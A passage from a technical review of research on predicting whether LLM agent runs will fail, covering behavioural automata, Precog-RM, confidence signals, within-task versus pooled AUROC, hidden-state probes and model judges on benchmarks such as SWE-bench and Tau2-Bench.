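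Checking only whether a run follows the machine's transitions predicts failure about as well as chance (AUROC of about 0.50), because failed runs follow the same transitions as successful ones. Cho and colleagues instead record how often the agent visited each state, when it did so, how long its messages were there and how often errors occurred. They add five measures of surprise and train a gradient-boosted classifier on all of these measurements.

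Its AUROC was 0.941 on the telecom tasks of Tau2-Bench, 0.903 on the web-browsing tasks of WebArena, 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.779 on the retail tasks of Tau2-Bench. All four scores come from judging complete trajectories. In a simpler model that shows the weight of each feature, the most important feature for SWE-agent was whether the run had reached the "submit" state, which nobody can know halfway through.

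The test data make the scores harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues randomly put 80% of runs in training and 20% in testing. In Tau2-Bench, four language models attempted identical tasks, so most tasks probably appear in both sets. When they trained on one language model's runs and tested on another's, still using the same tasks, the average AUROC over the three kinds of Tau2-Bench task was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same language model.

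For earlier forecasts, Cho and colleagues cut the runs at several points and used logistic regression on the per-state features. They tested SWE-agent and SWE-smith, a smaller set of 500 coding runs:

| Share of run seen | AUROC, SWE-agent | AUROC, SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| 25% | 0.656 | 0.687 |
| 50% | 0.726 | 0.681 |
| 75% | 0.726 | 0.688 |
| 100% | 0.773 | 0.682 |

On SWE-smith, watching the rest of the run didn't improve the forecasts at all. They probably depend on something settled near the start, such as the type of task, although with only 100 runs in the test set, chance could have affected the result. On SWE-agent, the forecasts did improve, but they already had nearly three-fifths of their final advantage over guessing after a tenth of the run.

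Cutting runs by percentage is impossible in live use, where a run's final length isn't known yet. It can also leak the outcome, because failed SWE-agent runs last 29 steps longer on average, so the first tenth of a failed run tends to be longer too. The leak doesn't seem to explain the early scores here, since a baseline of simple run statistics reached only 0.400 at the same point.

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor from two fixed rules, based on how often the agent returns to earlier activities and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent, the monitor raises its alarm on average 32% of the way through a run, with 85.9% precision and 95.5% recall. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would give 84.3% precision and 100% recall. The published figures imply that the monitor also flags about 84% of successful runs. A stricter repetition threshold, apparently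 applied to complete runs, had 95.6% precision and caught 45.1% of failures, which implies false alarms on only about 11% of successful runs.

### Comparing a run with earlier attempts

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduces Precog-RM, which, unlike EarlyEval and the automata, distinguishes a bad run from a hard task. It does this by comparing each run with other attempts at the same task.

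Precog-RM first uses a text-embedding model to convert each action and environment response into a list of 3,072 numbers. It leaves out the agent's written reasoning because Gill and colleagues found that including it did not improve the forecasts. A small transformer then condenses the sequence of lists into a single point $z$ in a 128-dimensional space.

The next step needs a few runs of the task with known outcomes. The average position of the successful runs is the success prototype, $c_{\text{pass}}$, and the average position of the failed runs is the failure prototype, $c_{\text{fail}}$. The estimated probability that a new run fails depends on its distance $d$ from each:

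$$P(\text{fail}) = \frac{e^{-d(z,\,c_{\text{fail}})}}{e^{-d(z,\,c_{\text{fail}})} + e^{-d(z,\,c_{\text{pass}})}}.$$

A run at distance 1 from the success prototype and distance 2 from the failure prototype has an estimated failure probability of 27%. If the distances are equal, the probability is 50%.

The transformer is trained to place runs with the same outcome near each other. Each of the 10,000 training rounds uses one task. Precog-RM forms prototypes from four successful and four failed runs, then uses them to classify four more of each. A new task requires new prototypes but no further training.

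Gill and colleagues tested it on Tau2-Bench, BFCLv3 (a benchmark of calling software functions) and AgentClinic (medical diagnosis with tools). They tried each task ten times and discarded it if every attempt had the same outcome. For each remaining task, they collected 50 runs per language model, and they held out a third of the tasks for testing. With about 33 labelled runs per test task, Precog-RM had these AUROCs:

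| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Next-80B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.781 |

The AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.95 are impressive because they are measured within tasks, so an easy task or a strong agent can't inflate them. Successful and failed attempts at the same task evidently look different.

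Most of that difference is already present in the embeddings. Gill and colleagues also averaged each run's embeddings and fitted a separate standard classifier for each task, which scored between 0.77 and 0.93. Precog-RM's main advantage is that it needs fewer labelled runs. Given two successes and two failures per task, it matched or beat the best simpler method given eight of each.

Precog-RM also works on language models that were absent from its training. It averaged 0.795 on other models' runs after training on one model's runs, and 0.835 after training on two. When it trained and tested on the same model, it averaged 0.858. The prototypes in these tests apparently still came from the new model's own runs, so the tests don't show that Precog-RM can judge an agent with no track record on the task.

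The need for labelled runs severely restricts the method, because a person who already has a successful attempt at a task usually has no reason to run it again. Successful attempts also reveal the answer, so measuring the distance to a success prototype is similar to checking work against a reference solution. Gill and colleagues also discarded tasks with uniform outcomes, which excluded every task that the agent always fails.

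Reinforcement learning is one setting that meets all these conditions. GRPO, a common training method, has a model attempt each task several times and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others. Completed attempts supply the labelled runs, and the model learns nothing anyway from tasks where every attempt has the same outcome. Gill and colleagues used a mid-run version of Precog-RM that stops an attempt once it predicts success or failure with enough confidence, and uses the predicted outcome as the attempt's reward. On Tau2-Bench's retail tasks, this cut training computation by up to 47.3%, and the trained model's success rate stayed within one standard deviation of the rate from ordinary training.

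The AUROCs above come from complete runs, so the training result is better evidence that the forecasts are useful early in a run. It is still indirect, because training can probably tolerate some wrong rewards, whereas a user loses work if a wrong forecast stops a run that would have succeeded.

### The agent's own uncertainty

The agent's own uncertainty is much easier to use because it requires no past runs. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early this uncertainty becomes informative in research tasks. Five open-weight language models searched the web to answer questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Li and colleagues also recorded signals computed from token probabilities,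 such as entropy and perplexity (which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own text).

At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal exceeded a mean of 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway score only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with the token signals did no better than confidence alone at any point.

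Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 60% over three unproductive searches. Its confidence was 55% at the fourth search, which combined the clues and led to the right person, and 95% at the end. The early confidence scores came from searches that had no bearing on the final answer.

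Switches occurred in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, by a conservative count based on phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In the five steps before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence, so confidence might improve there even without a switch. Humanity's Last Exam shows the same late rise in AUROC, although only 36.9% of its runs contain a detected switch. However, the timing analysis excluded runs shorter than 11 steps, and longer runs may switch more often.

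Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, are more optimistic. They argue that averages over a run hide the few moments that ruin it, so their score combines uncertainty with signs of trouble in the conversation and concentrates on the worst steps. On Tau2-Bench, TRACER measures:

- $U_t$, how improbable the language model found its own words at step $t$, ignoring numbers, common words and highly predictable tokens.
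- $D_{\text{rep}}(t)$, how closely the agent's message repeats a recent one in both meaning and wording. Requiring both avoids false alarms when the agent works through a list of similar items.
- $D^{A}_o(t)$, how far a tool's output differs in meaning from the agent's request.
- $D^{U}_o(t)$, how far the user's reply differs in meaning from what the agent had just said.

The risk of a step is the largest of these after weighting:

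$$r_t = \max\{U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{rep}}(t),\ \beta D^{A}_o(t),\ \gamma D^{U}_o(t)\}.$$

TRACER scores a whole run by taking a weighted average of the risk of its worst step and the mean risk of its worst few steps. In a 20-step run where one step has a risk of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the ordinary average is only 0.14. If TRACER used the worst two steps and weighted both parts equally, the score would be 0.7.

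Tayebati and colleagues report that TRACER improves AUROC by up to 37.1% over other uncertainty measures and allows earlier detection. If the improvement is relative, it could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.69. A higher AUROC on complete runs doesn't show that the warning came earlier. The researchers also prove that TRACER limits the probability of a breakdown, but the proof assumes that a step's chance of causing one is at most a constant multiple of its risk score, which is most of what a sceptic would want them to demonstrate.

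### Why the early warnings differ

The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because the tasks differ. A fruitless web search wastes time, but the agent can still find the answer. In customer service, cancelling the wrong order changes a database that the evaluator checks at the end. A score based on the worst moment in a run makes sense when mistakes persist, but on BrowseComp it would flag many runs that recover. Li and colleagues tested a similar score, the lowest confidence so far, and it hardly helped.

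The kind of evidence probably matters too. Stated confidence is the agent's opinion of its prospects, while repeated messages and tool errors have already happened. Raghu and colleagues found almost no information in one agent's stated confidence on Tau2-Bench, so the weakness isn't limited to research tasks. The behavioural features of Cho and colleagues reached 0.726 halfway through SWE-agent runs, well above the 0.60 that Li and colleagues found for confidence. At the end of a run, confidence does better, at 0.85 compared with 0.773 for behaviour. An agent that has just found an answer satisfying every clue has good reason to be confident, and a count of its searches and errors doesn't capture this.

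These numbers come from different tasks and agents, and the behavioural classifier may have benefited from seeing the same tasks in training. A fair comparison would test both kinds of evidence on the same runs, with each run cut off after the same number of steps and no task shared between training and test data. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that stated confidence predicts failure well once a run is finished but poorly early on, and that behaviour predicts it moderately well early on, for reasons that are still unclear.

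### Which behaviours predict success

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often coding agents find the right code but still fail. Their method, TRAJEVAL, compares a finished run with the reference patch. It measures the share of relevant files the agent opened and the shares of relevant functions it read and edited. They applied it to 16,758 runs by seven language models in three scaffolds.

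In the SWE-agent and OpenHands scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger language models edited at least half of the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failed runs. Editing the right functions is therefore a weak sign of success for a strong agent. This also limits what an automaton can detect, because the symbol "edit" stands for both correct and wrong changes.

Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 such failures from SWE-agent. In 29.1% of them, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch. In another 10.6%, it wrote something close to the correct fix and later overwrote or damaged it. In five runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference solution and then destroyed it. All five passed the tests when Kim and colleagues resubmitted them. Predicting success at the moment of the correct edit, as in Shi and colleagues'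 example, would have been wrong for those runs.

Repeatedly rewriting the same code could be a useful warning sign, because it is visible while a run is in progress. Judging how useful it is requires knowing how often it happens in successful runs as well as in failed ones. TRAJEVAL needs the reference patch to identify the right file.

Weaker agents tend to fail at an earlier stage. On SWE-bench Verified, 41.1% of the failures of Qwen3-8B, a small model, involved opening too few of the relevant files, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5. A predictor trained on weak agents might therefore learn to detect failed searches and miss the typical failures of a stronger agent. The pattern also depends on the tasks. On PolyBench Verified, which adds Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, even GPT-5 more often failed because it had read too few of the relevant functions than because it had edited them badly.

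## Telling a hard task from a bad run

Most AUROCs in research on failure prediction are pooled across tasks, so a high AUROC may show only that a predictor can identify hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times and solved django-10914 nine times but django-10973 only once. Suppose a predictor gives every run its task's failure rate as a score, 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973, regardless of what happens during the run.

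The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the agent failed django-10973 and solved django-10914. The score ranks these pairs correctly.
- In one pair, the agent failed django-10914 and solved django-10973. The score ranks this pair incorrectly.
- In the other 18 pairs, both runs attempted the same task. Their scores are equal, so each pair counts as half.

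The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, but within each task it is exactly 0.50. This score would help someone choose which task to give the agent, but not whether to stop an attempt already under way.

### Why pooled scores mostly compare tasks

Call the combination of one agent and one task a unit. Every pair of a failed and a successful run comes either from a single unit or from two different ones, so pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

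$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_u F_u S_u}{\left(\sum_u F_u\right)\left(\sum_u S_u\right)}.$$

Here $F_u$ and $S_u$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs in unit $u$, and $w$ is the share of pairs whose two runs come from the same unit. $A_{\text{within}}$ is the within-task AUROC, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over all other pairs. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.5 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82.

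The share $w$ shrinks as a benchmark adds tasks, because the number of same-task pairs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of that number. A benchmark made of 250 copies of the two Django tasks would have 4,500 same-task pairs out of 6.25 million, or 0.072%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a share of 0.068% in a real set of 500 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each. In larger sets the share was between 0.003% and 0.025%. In all of these sets, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC are therefore between different tasks.

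On the 500-task set, if a predictor's ranking of runs within each task improved from chance to perfect, but its ranking of runs from different tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003. In practice, a predictor that can tell how a run is going will also rank that run better against runs of other tasks, which raises pooled AUROC. But a higher pooled AUROC doesn't show whether the predictor is using information about the run or about the task.

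Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same formula for language models that solve problems without tools. Bulut points out that $w$ is zero when each problem has only one attempt, which is common. With such data, even a very high AUROC can't by itself show that a predictor detected anything about the attempt.

### Looking within tasks

To measure within-task AUROC, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues needed agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. They used five sets of runs:

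| Source | Agent | Runs | Tasks | Units with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% |

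LiveClawBench covers ten domains, and the other sets contain only coding tasks. Units where every attempt had the same outcome don't count towards within-task AUROC. The last column understates how often the outcome is uncertain, because a few attempts can easily all have the more common outcome. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task, three attempts will include both outcomes only 27% of the time, and ten attempts will do so 65% of the time.

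They mainly compare against a "difficulty oracle", which gives each run the failure rate of the same agent's other runs on the task. Excluding the run keeps its outcome out of its own prediction, but distorts comparisons within a task. On django-10914, one of ten runs failed. The oracle gives that run a failure rate of 0, because the other nine succeeded, and gives each successful run a rate of 1/9. As Bulut notes, a score computed this way misranks every same-task pair of a failure and a success. For comparisons within a task, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore used the task's average failure rate over all runs, which is the same for every run and so scores exactly 0.5.

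They then trained classifiers on the first few turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, errors, repetition, the variety of tools and the words in the text. They kept every task entirely in training or entirely in testing. These are the results on the SWE-agent runs:

| Forecast | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| After 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
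| After 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| After 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| After 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. On LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.50 to 0.54, while pooled AUROC was 0.73 to 0.75.

The oracle is impractical for a new task because it needs other attempts at the same task. A predictor that used only the issue text and the repository name had a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. The classifiers that read the first turns did better on both. On SWE-rebench, none of their advantage was specific to the run, so the first turns probably show how hard the task is, for instance through the size of the files or the errors that any attempt would meet. A failure prediction based on task difficulty is a reason to reconsider the task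 rather than restart the attempt.

For pooled prediction, a run's trajectory can add little once the outcomes of the agent's other attempts at the same task are known. On LiveClawBench, those outcomes alone gave an AUROC of 0.894, and adding the complete trajectory of the current run raised it only to 0.923.

### Published monitors and hidden states

Poor features could explain these low scores, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested other teams' monitors. They rebuilt Cho and colleagues' automaton, which predicts failure from the sequence of action types, and matched its published score on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806, compared with 0.799). After one turn, however, the rebuilt automaton had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507.

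EarlyEval, the classifier that stops benchmark runs early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC at that point was 0.500, because all attempts at a task still look identical. Over the first five steps, 14 versions of EarlyEval scored between 0.45 and 0.52 within tasks. At the end of the run they were still below 0.58, while pooled AUROC reached 0.77. On the SWE-agent runs, EarlyEval scored slightly higher within tasks, at 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps. These results support the suspicion that EarlyEval saves steps largely by recognizing tasks that other agents have attempted.

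The rebuilt automaton was also used to measure how much a predictor gains when runs are cut at a percentage of their final length. The predictor's AUROC was 0.630 when runs were cut at 25%, and 0.566 when every run was cut after a fixed number of turns, which gave it about as much to read. Final length alone scored 0.614. Much of the early score therefore came from the run's final length, which nobody knows during a live run. This direct comparison shows that the leak matters, although the weak run-statistics baseline of Cho and colleagues had suggested it was harmless.

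An agent's language model might also encode signs of failure that never appear in its messages. To look for them, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the exact text of the Latent Programming Horizons runs back through the models. They recorded the internal activations after one, three, five and ten turns and trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on them. Within tasks, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. The same activations almost perfectly identified the repository the agent was working in, with AUROCs of up to 1.00. Three measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every point, but their AUROC within tasks was only about 0.50.

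The probe experiment can't rule out a weak signal. For Laguna-XS.2, it had 142 units with both outcomes, enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 four times out of five, but it could easily have missed a true value of 0.53. The researchers also left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, so the results provide little evidence about long runs.

### Later turns and weaker agents

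The within-task scores on the SWE-agent data rise over the course of a run, but some runs end early and drop out of the later measurements. To check whether this explained the rise, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked only at the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. Among these runs, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Training a model directly to rank attempts at the same task helped only a little, giving an AUROC of 0.547 after five turns.

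Differences between attempts also appear late in another kind of work. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed Toolathlon, where 22 language models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. He then measured how closely each run's set of tools $T$ matched that list $C$:

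$$\frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}.$$

The measure is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Over complete runs, successful attempts scored 0.060 higher on average than failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Lee found no detectable difference at 10%, 25% or 50% of a run's final length, and only a barely significant one at 75%. The choice of first tool didn't predict the outcome.

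Lee concludes that agents gradually drift away from a task's usual solution and that this drift causes failure. After one unusual tool call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. But the causal claim is weaker than the comparison, because an agent may try unusual tools when it is already in trouble. The lack of an early difference is also partly due to the measure, since an agent that has called only one or two tools can't yet have matched or missed much of the list.

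Li and colleagues found that stated confidence became informative only at the end of web research, but they calculated each AUROC across all questions together, so some of the final 0.85 may reflect differences in question difficulty. Their finding that confidence becomes more informative after the agent's last change of direction is better supported, because it held when they grouped questions by difficulty.

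The agent's strength may matter as much as timing. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors tended to do worse on runs by more capable models (the rank correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66). Predictors scored 0.832 on the weakest model's runs, but 0.444 and 0.490 on those of the two strongest. On the SWE-agent runs, the score after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

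A plausible explanation is that weak agents get stuck in loops and repeat errors, while strong agents more often write a reasonable-looking fix that is wrong. The individual scores are very uncertain. Each model has, on average, only about 29 tasks with mixed outcomes, so chance could easily move its AUROC by 0.08. The overall correlation is more reliable than any of the 17 individual scores, but the models also differ in many ways besides capability.

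### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

Pooled scores also reflect differences between models, as the baseline that used each agent's average success rate showed. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) separates three causes of failure. An issue can be too hard for most models, a model can be too weak for many issues, or one run can fail on an issue the model usually solves. It makes sense to stop or ask a person when the issue is hard, switch to a stronger model when the model is weak, and retry after a bad run.

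Bad runs are common. Shi and Assunção analysed repeated runs by two Llama models on 522 issues. They attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue, 42% to differences between runs of the same model on the same issue, and only 4.6% to one model being unusually good at particular issues.

For their main test, Shi and Assunção used runs from seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified once. Of the 3,492 usable runs, 994 failed. The predictors follow the design of FailFast, a small monitor that Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained on partial trajectories and on the agent's progress in passing tests (*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, 2026), but they are simpler. Most are classifiers based on word frequencies, and none receives the issue text or the model's name.

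They compared the predictors with scores that ignore the agent's actions. Issue difficulty is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and model identity is the model's failure rate on the training issues. These are the AUROCs for runs that were still going at step 20:

| Score | All pairs | Same issue, different models | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
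| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model identity | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Difficulty and model | 0.929 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.317 |
| Predictor, last eight steps | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.678 | 0.415 |
| Predictor, all steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

The second column of scores, which Shi and Assunção call "within-issue", compares runs by different models, because each model attempted each issue only once. It is therefore not within-task AUROC. Model identity scores 0.724 in this column but would score exactly 0.5 on repeated runs by one model.

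The last two columns split these pairs by which model failed. A predictor that detected bad runs should do better than chance in both. Shi and Assunção's predictors do so only when the weaker model failed, and they fall below 0.5 when the stronger one did. They appear to have learned to recognize which model produced a trajectory. They are further above 0.5 on the weaker model's failures than they are below it on the stronger model's, but the combination of difficulty and model identity has the same imbalance and ignores the run, so the imbalance isn't evidence that the predictors use information about the run itself.

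Adding the predictor's score to difficulty and model identity didn't improve predictions. For the predictor that read all the steps so far, pooled AUROC changed by −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.000. Shi and Assunção had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.02 as equivalent to zero, and the changes for all 18 predictors they tested were that small. This limit is generous because difficulty and model identity already score 0.929. A rough calculation with bell-shaped score distributions suggests that an independent signal would need an AUROC of about 0.75 on its own to add 0.02. The narrow interval is therefore stronger evidence than the equivalence test that the predictor's score adds little.

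This agreement with Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues is not fully independent, because Wesley Assunção co-wrote both papers and both rely heavily on classifiers based on word frequencies. The results of Lee and Bulut, who each worked alone, are a better check.

### The same problem in mathematical reasoning

Researchers have also reported that a language model's hidden states predict whether it will solve a mathematics problem, sometimes from the first few tokens. Bulut first measured how well a predictor could do without reading the solution. He took 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and scored each by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. Although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873. Published probes of hidden states have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

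Bulut then reconstructed one of those probes using data that let him compare attempts at the same problem. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe that read the hidden states after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is indistinguishable from chance. The same was true at each of the nine later points he checked, up to 512 tokens.

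A probe trained on pooled data might have learned differences between problems instead of differences between attempts. Bulut therefore removed each problem's average activation and trained the probe again. It was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. When he fitted a separate probe to each problem, most of the signal came from three of the 22. Failures were rare on those three problems, and in two of them the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without much reasoning. A probe can therefore detect some bad attempts almost immediately, but not the common failures on hard problems.

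The parallel with agents is limited because the model here uses no tools, so it never receives an error message or a failed test that could reveal a mistake. Also, 512 tokens is short compared with ten turns of coding.

### How strong the argument is

Pooled AUROC mostly compares different tasks on any benchmark with many tasks, simply because of arithmetic. There is also strong evidence that a score can do well on these comparisons without using the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated the calculation on the customer-service tasks of Tau2-Bench, where the failure rate of an agent's other attempts had a median AUROC of 0.855.

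However, the highest run-blind scores depend on other attempts at the same task, by the same agent or by different ones. For new tasks, run-blind scores are lower, from about 0.6 with the simple text features above to 0.84 with the detailed ratings of Ge and colleagues, which included the reference solution. A monitor with a pooled AUROC of 0.85 on new tasks might therefore be detecting something about the run itself, but we can't tell from the pooled score alone.

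The separate claim that existing monitors barely detect bad runs early on is based on experiments. Those experiments mostly cover coding agents and the first ten or twenty turns, and the predictors were given no examples of success or failure on the task at hand. The clearest counterexample is Gill and colleagues' Precog-RM, which compares a run with earlier attempts at the same task and achieves within-task AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.95.

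### Why Precog-RM does so much better

The most obvious difference is that Precog-RM's main scores come from complete runs, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the other predictors are weak even on complete runs. EarlyEval stayed below 0.58 on complete SWE-rebench runs, and the classifiers of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached 0.587 on complete LiveClawBench runs and 0.656 on the Latent Programming Horizons runs.

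Labelled attempts at the same task probably matter more. With one success and one failure to compare against, Precog-RM had an AUROC of 0.871 on Tau2-Bench. Gill and colleagues also tested an untrained version of the network, with random weights. Given four successes and four failures per task, it scored 0.829, compared with 0.923 for the trained version. Most of the ability to separate good runs from bad therefore came from the examples. When they trained Precog-RM on other benchmarks, it did no better than the untrained network, even with labelled examples for each test task.

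These results fit the low scores of the other monitors. Successful runs of a task may look different from failed runs of the same task, even if failures on different tasks share no features that a predictor could learn. A wrong refund, for example, is easy to spot next to a correct one. Without such an example, a monitor has to work out the correct action, which is much of the task.

The studies differ less in how they selected tasks than it first appears. Gill and colleagues discarded tasks that the agent always solved or always failed, but within-task AUROC excludes such tasks in every study. However, they also required at least five successes and five failures in about 50 attempts, so their tasks had more evenly mixed outcomes than many of the units in the other studies. In AgentClinic, the medical benchmark, they kept only cases where ordering tests clearly improved the agent's success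 rate, which left 26 of 150 cases for GPT-5-mini. This filter favours tasks where the recorded actions affect the result.

The type of work probably contributes to the gap too. In Tau2-Bench and in the function-calling benchmark BFCLv3, success depends on making the right calls, and the trajectory contains both the calls and their effects. A coding agent can take all the usual steps and still write the wrong line. The strength of the agent doesn't explain the gap. On Tau2-Bench, Precog-RM scored 0.950 on runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest of the three models on that benchmark's telecom tasks, and 0.925 on runs by GPT-5-mini, the weakest. This reverses the pattern on LiveClawBench, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

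Precog-RM's results are more modest for unfinished runs. At a confidence threshold of 90%, its mid-run version stopped 45% of runs on Tau2-Bench and predicted 84% of those correctly. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37% and predicted 90% of those correctly. It saved 20% and 16% of all steps, respectively, which suggests that it typically made its predictions somewhat past the middle of a run. Accuracy isn't comparable with within-task AUROC, because guessing a task's more common outcome would also be right more than half the time. Still, these results are evidence that a run contains some information about its outcome before it ends, at least when labelled attempts are available.

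On AgentClinic, the same version was near chance at every threshold. To find out why, Gill and colleagues took finished consultations, removed the agent's final diagnosis and had the same model produce it again ten times. For the three models in their main experiments, between 17% and 34% of consultations led to a real mix of correct and incorrect diagnoses. Even a perfect predictor with access to everything before the diagnosis could have reached a within-task AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95. For GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer model, only 3% of consultations were this ambiguous, and the limit was 0.99. When the weaker models failed, the outcome was sometimes undecided until the final diagnosis, so the failure could not have been reliably detected earlier.

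## Language models as judges of agent runs

The predictors described so far learn from labelled runs, which someone has to collect first. A model judge needs only a prompt, so people can use one immediately on a new agent or a new kind of work. But its answers are not fitted to how often runs actually succeed.

### Setting up a judge

The person who sets up a judge chooses its input. For a coding agent, this can be the final patch alone or the whole trajectory. For a web agent, it can be screenshots or the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page. For a customer-service agent, it is usually the conversation, the tool calls and the company's policy. Some judges can also use tools to open files or look up the final state of a database.

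The judge then returns a verdict, a probability, rubric ratings, or a list of suspected defects. Ge and colleagues instead used rubric ratings as features of a task that nobody had attempted yet. Two error rates describe the quality of verdicts. False acceptance is the share of failed runs that the judge passes, and false rejection is the share of successful runs that it rejects.

A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on how the tests are presented to it. In an early example, Yadavally, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes*, had Claude 3 Opus read a patch and the hidden tests without running any code. The judge saw one test per prompt and predicted whether the patched code would pass it, and a patch counted as a failure if the judge expected any test to fail. It was right about 84.8% of individual tests and 71.4% of whole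 patches. When it saw all the tests in one prompt, it was right about only 35.0% of patches. Only 31.3% of the patches worked, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 68.7% of them, almost as many as with one test per prompt.

With a different prompt, a judge can forecast the outcome of an unfinished run instead of grading a finished one.

### Prompted forecasts

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a judge estimate an agent's chance of success before, during and after its work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The judge used the same language model as the agent. It could read files, search the code and inspect its history, but it couldn't run or change anything. Before the run, the judge had only the issue and the code. During the run it also had the trajectory so far, and afterwards it had the finished patch.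 In a final condition, it had to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

These are the average stated chances of success, with AUROCs in brackets:

| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the run | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
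| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the run | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the run, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

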